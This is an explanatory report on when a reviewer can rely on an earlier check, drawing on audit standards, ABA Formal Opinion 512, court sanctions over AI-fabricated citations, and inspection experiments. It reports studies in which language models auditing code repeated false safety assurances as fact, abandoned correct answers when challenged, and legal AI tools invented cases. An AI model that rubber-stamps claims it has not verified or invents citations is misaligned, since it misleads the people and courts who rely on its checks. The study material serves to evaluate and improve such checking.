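Auditors may soon have more freedom to rely on controls. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed a revised ISA 330. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, lists a clarification that evidence from a previous period may be appropriate to use. The proposal would also drop the requirement to test every material category of transactions and balances directly, however low the risk. Tests of controls alone would be enough only if the risk was not a significant one or near the higher end of the scale before controls, and the controls reduced it to an acceptably low level.

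The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for final standards, and according to AUASB they would apply to accounting periods beginning about 18 months after approval. The three-audit rule will therefore govern audits for some years. Reviewers of AI drafts should not adopt the same three-year interval. Companies often leave a payment procedure unchanged for that long, but a software vendor may replace a language model several times in one year. The useful part of the rule for these reviewers is its first step, finding out what has changed.

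### Whether there is a record

An auditor who relies on a test from an earlier audit must record their conclusions about relying on it. ISO 15189 requires laboratories to be able to identify automatically released results and to record the date and time they were selected. In offices, the only record of a check is often the word "checked" in a message, and sometimes a colleague only mentions the check in conversation.

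A useful record of an earlier check includes the checker's name, the version of the document, the source used for comparison, anything the check left out, and what the checker found. With this record, a reviewer can answer most other questions about the check quickly, without having to find the checker, who may be unavailable.

Records can also mislead. A form may tick the "reviewed" box by default, or the drafting program may add "verified against source" to its own text because similar documents contain that phrase. Neither is evidence that anyone checked the output. A medication list with two corrections in the margin is usually better evidence of a check than a tick alone, because it is hard to correct a dose without comparing it with something.

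### When testing a tool can replace checking each output

An earlier check may cover the tool rather than the particular document, as when a reviewer hears that the firm has tested the tool and found it accurate. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national organisation of US lawyers, addressed this in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Its ethics opinions are advisory, but courts and state regulators often consult them.

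According to the opinion, a lawyer who relies on a generative AI tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. The opinion's main example is a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool by reading a smaller set of contracts, comparing them with the summaries, and finding the summaries accurate, the lawyer would not necessarily have to read every contract.

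Finding no errors in a small sample is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a lawyer uses an AI tool to summarize 500 contracts, checks 30 summaries chosen at random and finds no errors. If the tool got 10% of summaries wrong, the chance of this result would be only about 4% (0.9^30), so an error rate that high is unlikely. But if the tool got 5% wrong, the chance would be about 21%, and roughly 23 of the remaining 470 summaries would contain errors. To have similar evidence against a 1% error rate, the lawyer would need to check about 300 summaries and find no errors.

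Whether 23 wrong summaries matter depends on what the summaries are used for. They may be tolerable in a first sort of old leases by renewal date, but not if a buyer will use the summaries to price a company. For much the same reason, ISA 330 requires auditors to run new tests of controls over significant risks.

The opinion's reasoning holds when the same tool does the same job on the same kind of document. A test on 30 standard office leases is good evidence of how the tool will handle another one, but poor evidence of how it will handle a scanned lease from 1974 with handwritten amendments. It is also little evidence of how the tool will do on a new task, since a tool that copies out termination dates perfectly may be bad at judging whether a termination clause is enforceable.

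A check of one version of the tool also doesn't carry over to a new version, and the reviewer may not know that the version has changed. The opinion calls generative AI tools "a rapidly moving target". Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, a study of language models that audit code, used dated model versions where vendors offered them and warned that the model behind an undated name may change. A firm that tested "the assistant" in March may be using a different model under the same name in June.

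The sampling argument also does not apply to court filings. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) stresses that the opinion treats these separately. Before submitting a paper to a court, lawyers must review the AI output, including its citations, and correct errors of fact and law. They must therefore look up the cases cited in each brief, even if checks of earlier briefs found no errors.

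### A vendor's accuracy figure

Formal Opinion 512 also suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's own experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. That experience matters because the label "legal" offers little protection. Robinson and his co-authors cite a Stanford University study by Magesh and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which found that leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers ran their tests in 2024, so the figures may not describe current products.

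LexisNexis, one of the companies whose tools were tested, had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Such a promise can mean only that every link leads to a real case, and the tool may still misstate what the case decided. A hurried buyer could easily take the promise to cover the tool's account of the case as well.

A reviewer also needs to know what an accuracy percentage counts. Suppose a vendor reports that its letter-writing program is 99% accurate, meaning that 99% of the individual facts in its letters are right. If a letter contains 20 facts and errors fall independently, about 18% of letters will contain at least one error. A family doctor who receives ten letters a day would see nearly two wrong ones on average. The vendor's figure could be correct, but a reviewer who signs whole letters needs to know how many letters contain an error.

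A vendor also chooses the test documents and has a stake in the product. Its figure can help a hospital decide which tools to try, but a small test on the hospital's own records, run by people who did not choose the tool, is a better reason to rely on the tool.

### A model that checks its own output, or another model's

The easiest machine check is to ask the model that wrote the draft to review it. In their survey of earlier research, Liu and Gao describe the results as contested. Repeated self-criticism improves some kinds of work, but without outside feedback, models generally failed to correct errors in their own reasoning and sometimes made things worse. They did best when they could use a reliable external reference. Most of this research is from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better.

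Asking the model "are you sure?" is a particularly bad test, since other studies found that models often abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it, even with an invalid argument. If the model changes its answer, the reviewer can't tell whether it found a mistake or gave way to the question, and if it confirms the answer, it may only be repeating it. Giving the model the chart and asking it to compare each dose with it is more useful, because the answer then depends on something other than the draft.

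A second model from another company is less likely to share every quirk of the first, but their errors may still overlap, which would make the second check worth less. The second model may also be a poor checker. One of the models that Liu and Gao tested found only 45% of the faulty pieces of code when it worked without help, so its finding no problems would be weak evidence that code is sound. Another, which reasoned at more length, found 78% but cleared only 36% of the pieces whose fault programmers had already repaired, so its reporting a problem would be weak evidence of a fault.

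The second model may also see the first tool's findings before it starts. It can then show a bias similar to that of a human reviewer who hears that somebody has already checked the draft.

### How language models treat another tool's findings

Liu and Gao measured this with static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. A static analysis tool might flag code that never checks whether a number is too large for the memory set aside for it. Many companies now pass these warnings to a language model, which decides whether the code is safe.

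The researchers used 916 pairs of functions (self-contained pieces of code) written in C or C++. Each pair consisted of a function with a known security fault and the same function after programmers had fixed it. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits in total. Along with the code, a model received no notes, true notes of various kinds, or false notes that the researchers had invented.

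The false notes were of two kinds. A false assurance was attached to faulty code and described a missing safety check as present. For example, one described line 12 as making sure a number was not negative, when line 12 only ended the function and returned an error code. A false alarm was attached to repaired code and described a safety check as missing when it was there. In both cases, the model could tell that the note was false by reading the function.

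True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. False assurances lowered it more. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the faulty functions when the notes were true, but 64% when they contained false assurances about the same operations. In a later round with seven models not used before in the study, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points.

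False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and with deepseek-chat they raised it from 67% to 79% on the repaired functions. The models' answers suggest that this is because a model typically responded to an alarm by going to the line in question, finding the safety check and dismissing the alarm. After an assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. By the researchers' automatic count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

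When the same model was given each claim separately and told to test it against the code, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Liu and Gao conclude that the gap arises mainly because models don't check assurances, and much less because they are unable to. This is plausible, though they tested it on only one model, and false assurances were still somewhat harder to refute completely when a function had several.

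They then tried to make the models more careful, and most of the obvious remedies disappointed:

| Remedy | Effect on detecting faulty code despite false assurances |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | 11 points better, but not statistically significant |
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | 18 points better at first; about 8 points, and not significant, on new code |
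| Print the relevant line of code beside each note | No effect, even though the line contradicted the note |
| Remove all assurances | No effect, and 10 points worse when the notes were true |
| Have the model judge the code before it sees the notes | About 5 points better |
| Test each claim in a separate request and hide the rejected ones | About 6 points better |
| Test each claim in a separate request and show which ones the code contradicts | 13 points better in development; 12 points better on 300 new pairs |

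The last remedy has the best support because the researchers chose it and fixed their hypothesis before testing it on the 300 new pairs. It also did no harm when the notes were true. With a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was only six points and could have been due to chance. The method doubles the number of requests to the model.

The second remedy, rewording the notes, produced a large gain on the code that the researchers had used to choose among remedies, but most of that gain vanished on other code. A company that buys or builds such a system will probably overstate its accuracy in the same way if it tries several prompts and reports the best result on the same test documents.

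Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, and real tools make other kinds of mistakes. Some real errors would be harder to refute from the code alone, so the damage could be greater in practice. The models all came from four Chinese companies, so the study provides no direct evidence about models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. The study also covers only short pieces of code, not letters or legal briefs.

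A reviewer told that a second model has confirmed a tool's findings can ask whether that model saw the findings before doing its own check, and whether it tested each reassuring claim separately against the source. If it only read the tool's report and agreed, the reviewer has just one check to judge.

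## Court decisions on reviewers who were told or assumed the work was checked

Believing that a court filing had been checked is almost never a complete defence for the lawyer who signed it. Lawyers have raised this defence in many recent cases about citations invented by an AI tool, and judges have nearly always held that the signer broke the rules anyway. Judges give the explanation more weight when choosing a penalty. A signer who trusted the drafter usually pays less than the drafter, and a few pay nothing.

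UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counted more than 225 federal cases involving such filings in the first quarter of 2026. The cases relevant here concern people who did not use the AI tool but whose names appeared on the filing.

### Five signatures on one brief

The fullest ruling of this kind is *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Kansas. Lexos claimed that Overstock had infringed its patents on changing the image of a computer's cursor. Lexos's technical expert had worked from an incomplete definition of "cursor image", and in June 2025 Overstock asked the judge to exclude his evidence.

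Five lawyers signed Lexos's response and filed it on 7 July 2025, the day it was due. It misused legal authority in eleven places. One case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its docket number belonged to a social security appeal handled by the same judge, Julie Robinson. Most of the other cases were real, but the brief attributed invented quotations to them or cited them for things they had not decided. For example, it cited *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* to support admitting an expert who had used a wrong definition, but the appeal court in that case had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence largely for that reason. A reviewer who confirmed only that each case existed would have caught *Hockett* and one wrong reference, but missed almost all the other errors.

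In their reply, Overstock's lawyers pointed out the errors. Lexos then asked to file a corrected brief with new authorities. Judge Robinson refused the new material, struck the brief and let Lexos refile it without the bad citations, which left only three of its case citations. She also ordered all five signers to explain themselves under penalty of perjury. In February 2026 she held that all five had violated Rule 11, publicly admonished them, and set further penalties individually.

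| Signer | Part in the briefs | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel from a small Texas practice | Wrote the response, using ChatGPT to find cases | $5,000; loss of permission to appear in the court; must report himself to his state regulators and certify new checking procedures |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer and managing member of another Texas firm | Never read it | $3,000; must certify new procedures at his firm |
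| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel at Joe's firm | Never read it; abroad on a family holiday | $3,000 |
| David Cooper, local counsel in Kansas | Read it on the day it was due; checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, associate at Joe's firm | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small typing corrections | None |

Seth's mother and aunt were in hospital that summer, and both died in July or early August. He swore that he had never used ChatGPT before and had turned to it as a "shortcut" for finding cases. For his second draft he told it to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's motion, with supporting case law. He said he had meant to check the results before filing but did not, either because he wrongly thought he had already checked them or because of his "scrambled state of mind".

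Judge Robinson accepted that Seth had not set out to deceive anyone, and she took his family's situation into account. But she could not understand why he had not told any of his co-counsel, even in general terms, that he needed help. Kula had appeared at the hearing on the patents' definitions and should have been able to take over. Seth could also have asked for more time, since caring for dying relatives would certainly have been good cause. Nobody on the team had asked for an extension or, apparently, even discussed one.

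She also faulted him for using a tool he admitted he did not understand, and for describing the brief as about 95% human work when ChatGPT had supplied every citation except the generic ones. His promise never again to look for case law with AI did not satisfy her, because it did not address his failure to understand the tool or to check its output.

Joe and Kula said that Seth had been responsible for the briefs, and that they had no reason to suspect AI use because their own firm banned it for court documents. The judge pointed out that the ban did not bind Seth, who worked elsewhere, and that Joe had said nothing about how the firm enforced it. She reasoned that a ban without training or verification would not prevent a repeat, particularly when the firm shared a brief with outsiders. She also said that both men "did not have to sign", and gave their lack of remorse as one reason for the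 fines.

Cooper was in much the same position as the hurried reviewer in this report. He received finished drafts from experienced colleagues a few hours before the deadline, read them in full and understood the arguments. None of the citations seemed odd, so he trusted the drafters and did not look any up. He inferred that the citations had been checked from who had written the drafts, and did not claim that anyone had told him so.

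The judge held that the local lawyer had delegated a duty that he could not delegate. Out-of-state lawyers cannot file papers directly in that court, and a local lawyer's name gives their work a presumption of legitimacy. She also counted against him that he had once found and corrected an incomplete citation in a draft from the same team, and so knew that their drafts could contain errors. In his favour, he admitted that he should have checked, and had voluntarily stopped sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for twelve months. His firm is writing a policy that will require its lawyers to check every citation themselves when they act as local counsel.

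Doell's superiors had put him in what the judge called an "untenable position". They asked him to tidy a draft brief by a patent lawyer with thirty years' experience, and nobody expected him to question the law in it. Because his role was limited, the judge did not fine him. She still found a violation, because the test is what a reasonable lawyer would have done, and a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the errors.

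Seth had asked her to punish only him, but that didn't help the others, because each had made a separate certification by signing. Law360's *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.Com, Inc* (2026) reports that Overstock won the case in March because Lexos's theory of infringement did not fit the court's definitions, so sound citations might not have changed the outcome for the client.

### Trusting the drafter's reputation

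Judge Robinson drew on *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Wyoming. Three lawyers' names appeared on motions that cited nine cases, eight of them invented. The drafter, Rudwin Ayala, had uploaded his text to his firm's in-house AI platform with instructions such as "add more case law". His supervisor, T. Michael Morgan, and the local counsel, Taly Goody, had apparently never received a copy. They had relied on Ayala's reputation and experience.

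The judge considered their failure to read the motions irrelevant to whether they had broken the rule. He also observed that a reader who knew nothing about AI could have spotted the trouble, because the invented citations gave no page numbers within the cases and only a year where a legal database would supply the full date. Bloomberg Government's *Morgan & Morgan Lawyers Fined for 'Hallucinated' AI Citations* reports fines of $3,000 for Ayala and $1,000 each for the other two. The judge did not sanction their firm, which had already taken steps to make its lawyers verify AI output.

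He wrote that if Morgan or Goody had made some inquiry into the motions, this "may be a closer call", though he thought that any inquiry would probably have uncovered the fakes. Cooper did make some inquiry by reading two briefs in full, but the Kansas court still found a violation because he had not looked into the law that the briefs cited. His fine was the same as Morgan's and Goody's, although they had made less inquiry than he had.

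In October 2025, in *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma held lawyers responsible for filings they had not signed. Harrison Howie alone had signed all eleven filings, in which the court found 28 false or misleading citations. He said he had asked ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and that it had "changed his citations". Two of his colleagues had kept relying on the filings in hearings and depositions without examining them. The local counsel, who had entered his appearance "as a favor", admitted never reviewing anything.

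The judge held all four responsible. This fits the wording of Rule 11, which covers lawyers who sign a paper or later argue from it. That wording is harder to apply to the local counsel, who did neither, and in that case the judge relied on the supervisory purpose of the role. According to *The Essential Human Dimension in Legal Drafting*, the four had to pay a total of $6,000, plus legal fees.

In *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), a federal judge in New Mexico found a violation by a lawyer who had "outsourced his duties to another attorney" and filed the result under his own name without adequately reviewing it. In a federal case in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer named Anderson admitted that she had wrongly relied on her firm's junior attorney, whom she dismissed.

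In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance case, no one was clear about whose job it was to check the work. One lawyer used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who built it into the brief. No one at either firm checked the citations. A special master, appointed by the court to handle such disputes, ordered the two firms to pay the other side about $31,000 but did not penalise the individual lawyers. That makes sense when the fault lies in the handover. At the end of 2025, a state court in Cook County, Illinois, also put most of the cost on the firm. UIC Law Library reports that the court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500 over a brief that misrepresented the law fourteen times.

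### When someone really had been told to check

In almost all of these cases, the signer believed someone had checked the work when nobody had. *Hill v. Workday* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is different because the lawyer had arranged a check. Katherine Cervantes used CoCounsel, an AI research tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, for the first time on a short joint letter to the court. She told a paralegal to review the citations, but the paralegal missed one that Cervantes had not looked at herself.

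Magistrate Judge Peter Kang thought the citation was an obvious fake because its party names, docket number, date and court did not match one another. He called it "Frankensteinian". He accepted that lawyers normally and properly delegate work to staff, but held that the lawyer remains responsible for what reaches the court. Checking takes little effort with modern tools, and the tool in this case was new to the lawyer. He also disliked that her explanation changed from a software glitch to a copying error.

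Even so, he did not fine her. She had replied the same day, shown real regret, and stopped pointing to the paralegal, and she was fairly junior. He ordered four hours of training and made her circulate his order around the firm. The incomplete check itself earned her little credit, since it was not among the five mitigating circumstances he listed.

The judge's order against Cervantes's supervisor, Lenden Webb, followed in April (*Hill v. Workday*, 2026). Webb owned the firm and his name was in the letter's signature block, but he had not read the letter. He trusted Cervantes because he had trained her and worked with her for seven years. He had read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy, but a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the product could invent cases.

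Judge Kang fined Webb $1,001, which Webb had to pay himself, and ordered him to take four hours of training, half of it on supervising junior lawyers and staff. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) called the sanction apparently rare because the judge imposed it mainly for poor supervision. Kang credited Webb for accepting responsibility and for his firm's new checking software and training. But he noted "with some lingering concern" that Webb had described no new procedure for personally checking the citations in briefs filed under his own name.

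Webb did better than William Lunsford, a partner and practice group leader whose name was on two defective motions in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal case in Alabama. As Judge Kang recounts it, Lunsford tried to avoid the hearing, then apologized while describing how little he personally did to make sure his team's motions were true. His large firm had both training and AI policies. The Alabama judge concluded that a fine would not be enough. She publicly reprimanded the lawyers involved, removed them from the case and made them send her order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in their other cases.

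England's High Court decided *Ayinde v. Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank* together in June 2025. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had put his name to court papers that cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. His client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research rather than the other way round. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases, and the judges did not believe her account of where they came from.

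The judges decided against contempt proceedings in both cases but referred the lawyers to their regulators. They treated a lawyer who accepts the work of someone who used AI as owing the same duty as a lawyer who uses it directly, and compared this to a lawyer's ordinary responsibility for a trainee's work. American judges reach much the same result from the wording of Rule 11, but the result does not seem to depend on that rule.

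### Rulings that reduced or excused the blame

The most lenient of the recent appeal rulings is *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026. A lawyer for a Polish woman seeking an immigration waiver had cited two cases and a quotation that did not exist. The lawyer denied using AI, saying she was "way too technologically challenged". She said she had "presumably" copied the passage from another brief several months earlier, but she could not find that brief. Her firm's caseload had grown sharply with immigration enforcement in Chicago.

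The judges only admonished her. They believed her, partly because the errors were few and mostly supported an undisputed point, the standard by which the appeal court should review the case. She had also apologised and taken responsibility. They did not accept copying from an earlier brief as an excuse, and reminded lawyers that they can now submit a whole brief to a legal database to check its citations. They mentioned her heavy caseload when describing her explanation, but did not give it as a reason for leniency.

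The same court fined another lawyer $5,000 in 2026. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that he blamed the use of AI on a lawyer who had not formally appeared in the case, and admitted filing the brief without reviewing it. About half the cases it cited did not exist or were falsely attributed to the Seventh Circuit, almost none of its quotations could be traced, and it misdescribed the testimony. Like the first lawyer, he had trusted someone else's text, but his brief had more errors, they concerned the substance of the appeal, and he had not read it.

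*Dec* has already influenced a lower court. Konnath (2026), in *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, reports that a federal judge in Indiana pointed to recent Seventh Circuit guidance when he cut a proposed sanction from $7,500 to $2,000. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Dec* with *United States v. Farris*, a Sixth Circuit decision from the same week, and finds that the courts agreed on the duty to verify but differed on the consequences. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case with fifteen fake citations in which the judge penalised the client as well as the lawyers. It contrasts that case with *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (2025), where a firm that was forthright about its mistake avoided sanctions.

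All these rulings reduce the penalty without removing the duty. The nearest thing to a true defence depends on who raised the problem. When the opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the signer normally has a chance to withdraw the paper first. When a judge acts unprompted, that chance may be gone, so the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in 2023 that the judge must find bad faith before imposing sanctions. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ordinarily reserves such sanctions for conduct close to contempt of court.

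It is hard to accuse a lawyer of bad faith if they sincerely believed that a colleague had checked the citations. In those courts, that belief could therefore defeat a Rule 11 sanction that the judge initiated, even if the lawyer was careless. Judge Robinson cited both rulings in *Lexos* but followed her own circuit, which asks only what a reasonable lawyer would have done. The protection also applies only to Rule 11, which does not cover disputes over the exchange of evidence, and Judge Kang punished Webb under the court's local rules and its inherent power to discipline lawyers.

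Time pressure has rarely worked as an excuse. Judge Kang cites *Davis v. Marion County* (2025), in which an Indiana lawyer filed a paralegal's draft with fake citations and said that he "did not have time" to review it carefully. The judge in that case answered that looking up the citations would have taken only a few minutes. The Kansas court was gentler with Seth but made a similar point, that he could have got more time or help. Both courts assumed that the signer had an alternative. None of these rulings concerns a lawyer who asked for an extension, did not get one, and then had to choose what to check.

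### Whether the other side should have noticed

A signer might hope that an opponent will catch what their own team missed, and in several of these cases the opponent did. Overstock's lawyers made a table of the errors, and Walmart's side raised the possible use of AI eight days before the Wyoming judge issued his order. But judges have begun to notice when opposing lawyers miss fake citations, and lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a new duty to check the other side's citations.

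The argument started in California with *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which the appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for briefs full of invented quotations. The court also refused to award the winning side its legal fees. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* explains that this was partly because the winning lawyers had not told the court about the fake citations and seemed not to have known of them.

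Later that year, the judge in *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025) found non-existent cases in a motion to send a dispute to arbitration, and ordered the lawyers who had filed it to explain them. The judge asked the opposing lawyers why nobody had discovered the problem before the court did its own research. In the Pennsylvania case, the judge had begun drafting an order about one side's false citations, then waited to see whether the other side would use any too. The other side used none, but it flagged only one false quotation.

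In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit judges wrote that the government's failure to catch the errors "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, think the law "may be edging toward yes" on whether lawyers must catch an opponent's fabrications. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) goes further, saying that the court "clarified the responsibilities" of opposing counsel. That seems too strong, because the judges expressed only mild disapproval, in a single sentence, and attached no rule to it.

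The practical case for such a duty is that opposing lawyers have the best reason to read the cited cases, and a judge who trusts a fake one may decide wrongly. But their clients would pay for checking work that the other side had already certified. Rule 11 makes lawyers answer for the papers they present, not for an opponent's brief. So far, opponents who missed fakes have faced lost fees, an order to explain and some criticism, but none of the courts just described fined them for it.

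Once an opponent raises a problem, a reviewer can no longer rely on any earlier check. In *Mattox*, the other side told Howie's team that several cases could not be found, and the team responded with a motion to correct "clerical and formatting errors". The judge regarded that as misleading and counted it heavily against them. A Louisiana appeal court held in *In re Kenney* (2025) that a lawyer who learns of one false citation must personally review every citation, not just those the opponent or judge has pointed out.

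### A wall that three parties left to one another

In *Clay v. Crump*, reported in 1964, England's Court of Appeal considered the collapse of an old wall on a building site. The plan had been to demolish the wall, but the owner wanted to keep it for a while to discourage trespassers. The architect asked the demolition contractors whether it was safe to leave and accepted their answer without examining the wall. The contractors left it standing, although digging had weakened its support. The builders who took over the site assumed that the others had dealt with it and did not inspect it properly. The wall fell on a hut, killing two workmen and injuring Clay, a labourer.

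The architect argued that he was no longer responsible for the accident because the demolition contractors and the builders had each had an opportunity to inspect the wall after him. The judges disagreed and held all three liable, assigning 42% of the damages to the architect, 38% to the demolition contractors and 20% to the builders.

Clay sued for negligence, so the court had to decide whether each party had taken reasonable care for the people who would work near the wall. The later inspections did not excuse the architect, because they were only a possibility and nobody had carried them out properly. The builders bore a smaller share of the blame because two earlier parties knew more about the wall. The five signers in *Lexos* were in a similar position. Each had expected somebody else to check, and Judge Robinson also divided the blame unequally among them.

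### What separates excused from blamed reliance

The outcomes differ partly because of what each signer could have found out. Signers who trusted a drafter have fared badly in the recent cases because a citation is easy to look up, unlike the facts missing in *Miller v. Bittner* and *CTC Imports*. A doctor who signs a letter containing a laboratory's potassium result can't repeat the test, and so is more like the lawyers in *Miller*. If the letter gives a dose that appears in a chart on the same screen, the doctor is more like Cooper.

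Whether the earlier check took place also matters, but a real check does not always protect the signer. The lawyers in *Garr* had to pay sanctions even though the investigation they relied on was adequate. Judge Kang quotes the case as requiring a signer to make a reasonable inquiry "personally". Cervantes had ordered a real check and still received an admonishment.

The rulings do not settle what would happen to a signer who asked a competent colleague to read every cited case, saw the colleague's notes, checked a few of the cases and still missed a fake. Judge Kang accepted delegation, which suggests leniency. But the California judges in *Noland* said that a filing should contain no citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", so someone else's check would not be enough, however careful. The signer would probably have a strong case for a light penalty, and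 perhaps for no penalty in Wyoming.

Penalties depend heavily on the signer's rank and on what the signer did after the error came out, which have little to do with the quality of the earlier check. Doell paid nothing, while a partner who led his practice group received the heaviest penalty in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Prompt admission helped Cooper, Cervantes and the lawyer in *Dec*, and denying any wrongdoing hurt Joe and Kula. Neither factor helps a reviewer decide whether to trust a check before signing. Cooper's fine is more useful to a reviewer with ten minutes left to decide. He had read every word, and he would probably have avoided the violation by looking up the cases the argument depended on or by declining to sign.

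## What a second reviewer adds after a known first check

When a lawyer looks up the citations in a brief that a colleague has already checked, the second check is worthwhile if it catches errors the colleague missed. How many it catches depends on how careful the second lawyer is and on the dependence between the two checks, meaning how much a miss by the first lawyer makes a miss by the second more likely.

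A second check adds a lot if it is independent of the first. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of inspectors who each find 70% of faulty components. The first misses 30% of the faults and the second misses 30% of those, so 9% go undetected and the pair catches 91%. A third inspector would bring the total to 97.3%.

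Real checkers seldom work this independently. Some errors are hard for anyone to catch, such as a real case cited for a point it almost supports. The second checker may also be less careful after hearing of the first check, or may follow the first checker's findings. An office can't make hard errors easy to catch, but it can withhold the first checker's findings from the second, which is called a blinded second check.

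### Five defects that a robot missed

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students checked 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and each student could sharpen only a small square at a time by moving the mouse over it, which let the researchers record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long.

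One group worked alone. The researchers told the other group that an industrial robot arm called Panda would inspect each board first, and asked them to find any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. Both groups watched the robot move a camera over some boards before they started. The robot could not actually inspect anything, and the researchers had placed its marks themselves. In the first 240 images, the robot group saw a red mark around every defect. In the last 80, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

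The robot group found 3.3 of those five defects on average, and the solo group found 4.2. People therefore missed about 34% of the five after the robot's check and 15% without it. Yet both groups uncovered roughly 90% of the board area and spent about the same time on it. Both also reported working hard and feeling responsible for the result.

The researchers suspect that the robot group looked at the defects without taking them in. They compare this with an earlier experiment in which people working with an automated assistant opened information that would have exposed an error, but missed the error and could not say afterwards what the information was. If they are right, a log showing that a reviewer opened all forty cited cases is poor evidence of a good second check.

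The experiment was small, and the result is fragile. The researchers had predicted that the robot group would do worse, and the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test for that direction. A two-sided test would put it just outside the usual threshold. The participants were students, who may have been more diligent in a laboratory than a tired inspector on a night shift, so the effect at work could be larger.

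The design also can't show why the robot group was less attentive. The solo group had neither a partner nor any marks, so the cause could have been either the marks or the mere idea of a partner. The difference matters to an office, which can hide a first checker's marks but can't easily hide that a check took place.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI programs. Cymek and colleagues chose a robot with a body because people tend to treat such machines as social partners, and they called for similar tests with AI that has no body. The social effect might be weaker with a program. But the language models in Liu and Gao's study of code audits also accepted false assurances, presumably not for social reasons, which suggests that a finding can mislead the next checker without any social effect.

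### Second inspectors who could or could not see the first one's marks

Cymek separated the two possible causes in a pair of experiments. Participants looked for the letter E and ignored the letter F in noisy grey images that imitated mammograms. Targets were rare, as in breast cancer screening, with 36 in 320 images. A frame around the image turned yellow and then pink if a participant took too long, but they could keep looking.

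In the first experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second inspector of a pair. The paired participants heard that their partner would not see their results and that only the pair's combined performance would count. Cymek found no sign of social loafing in either position, although one would expect it in these conditions. The second inspectors searched about as much of each image as people working alone, for about as long, and found at least as many targets.

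The second experiment had 57 participants and used the same task, except that second inspectors saw marks they believed their partner had made. Cymek scripted these marks to be correct and complete for the first 240 images. The last 80 images contained nine targets but no marks, as if a reliable colleague had suddenly stopped paying attention.

| Inspector | Targets found out of nine, marks hidden | Targets found out of nine, marks visible | Seconds per image, marks visible | False alarms in the whole task, marks visible |
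|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.6 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| First | 4.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Second | 4.1 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 6.4 | 6.1 | 16.0 | 4.3 |

The figures for hidden marks are averages over four blocks of images with nine targets each, and those for visible marks come from the last block.

Second inspectors who could see a colleague's marks spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors did. They also spent slightly less time and found slightly fewer targets than people working alone, but both differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference was that they made very few false alarms of their own, meaning marks on things that were not targets.

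Pairs found many more targets than individuals in both experiments. With the marks hidden, pairs found 71% of targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two independent people who each found 40% would together find about 64% (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). The pairs found slightly more because their members happened to do slightly better than the solo inspectors.

Cymek concludes that neither arrangement was clearly better for the pair as a whole. The design gives that conclusion limited weight because no second inspector in either experiment checked a real partner's work. The partners' computers were not connected, and Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by adding up what two people had found. In the second experiment, the combined score adds a real first inspector's finds to those of a second inspector who had seen invented marks instead of the first inspector's.

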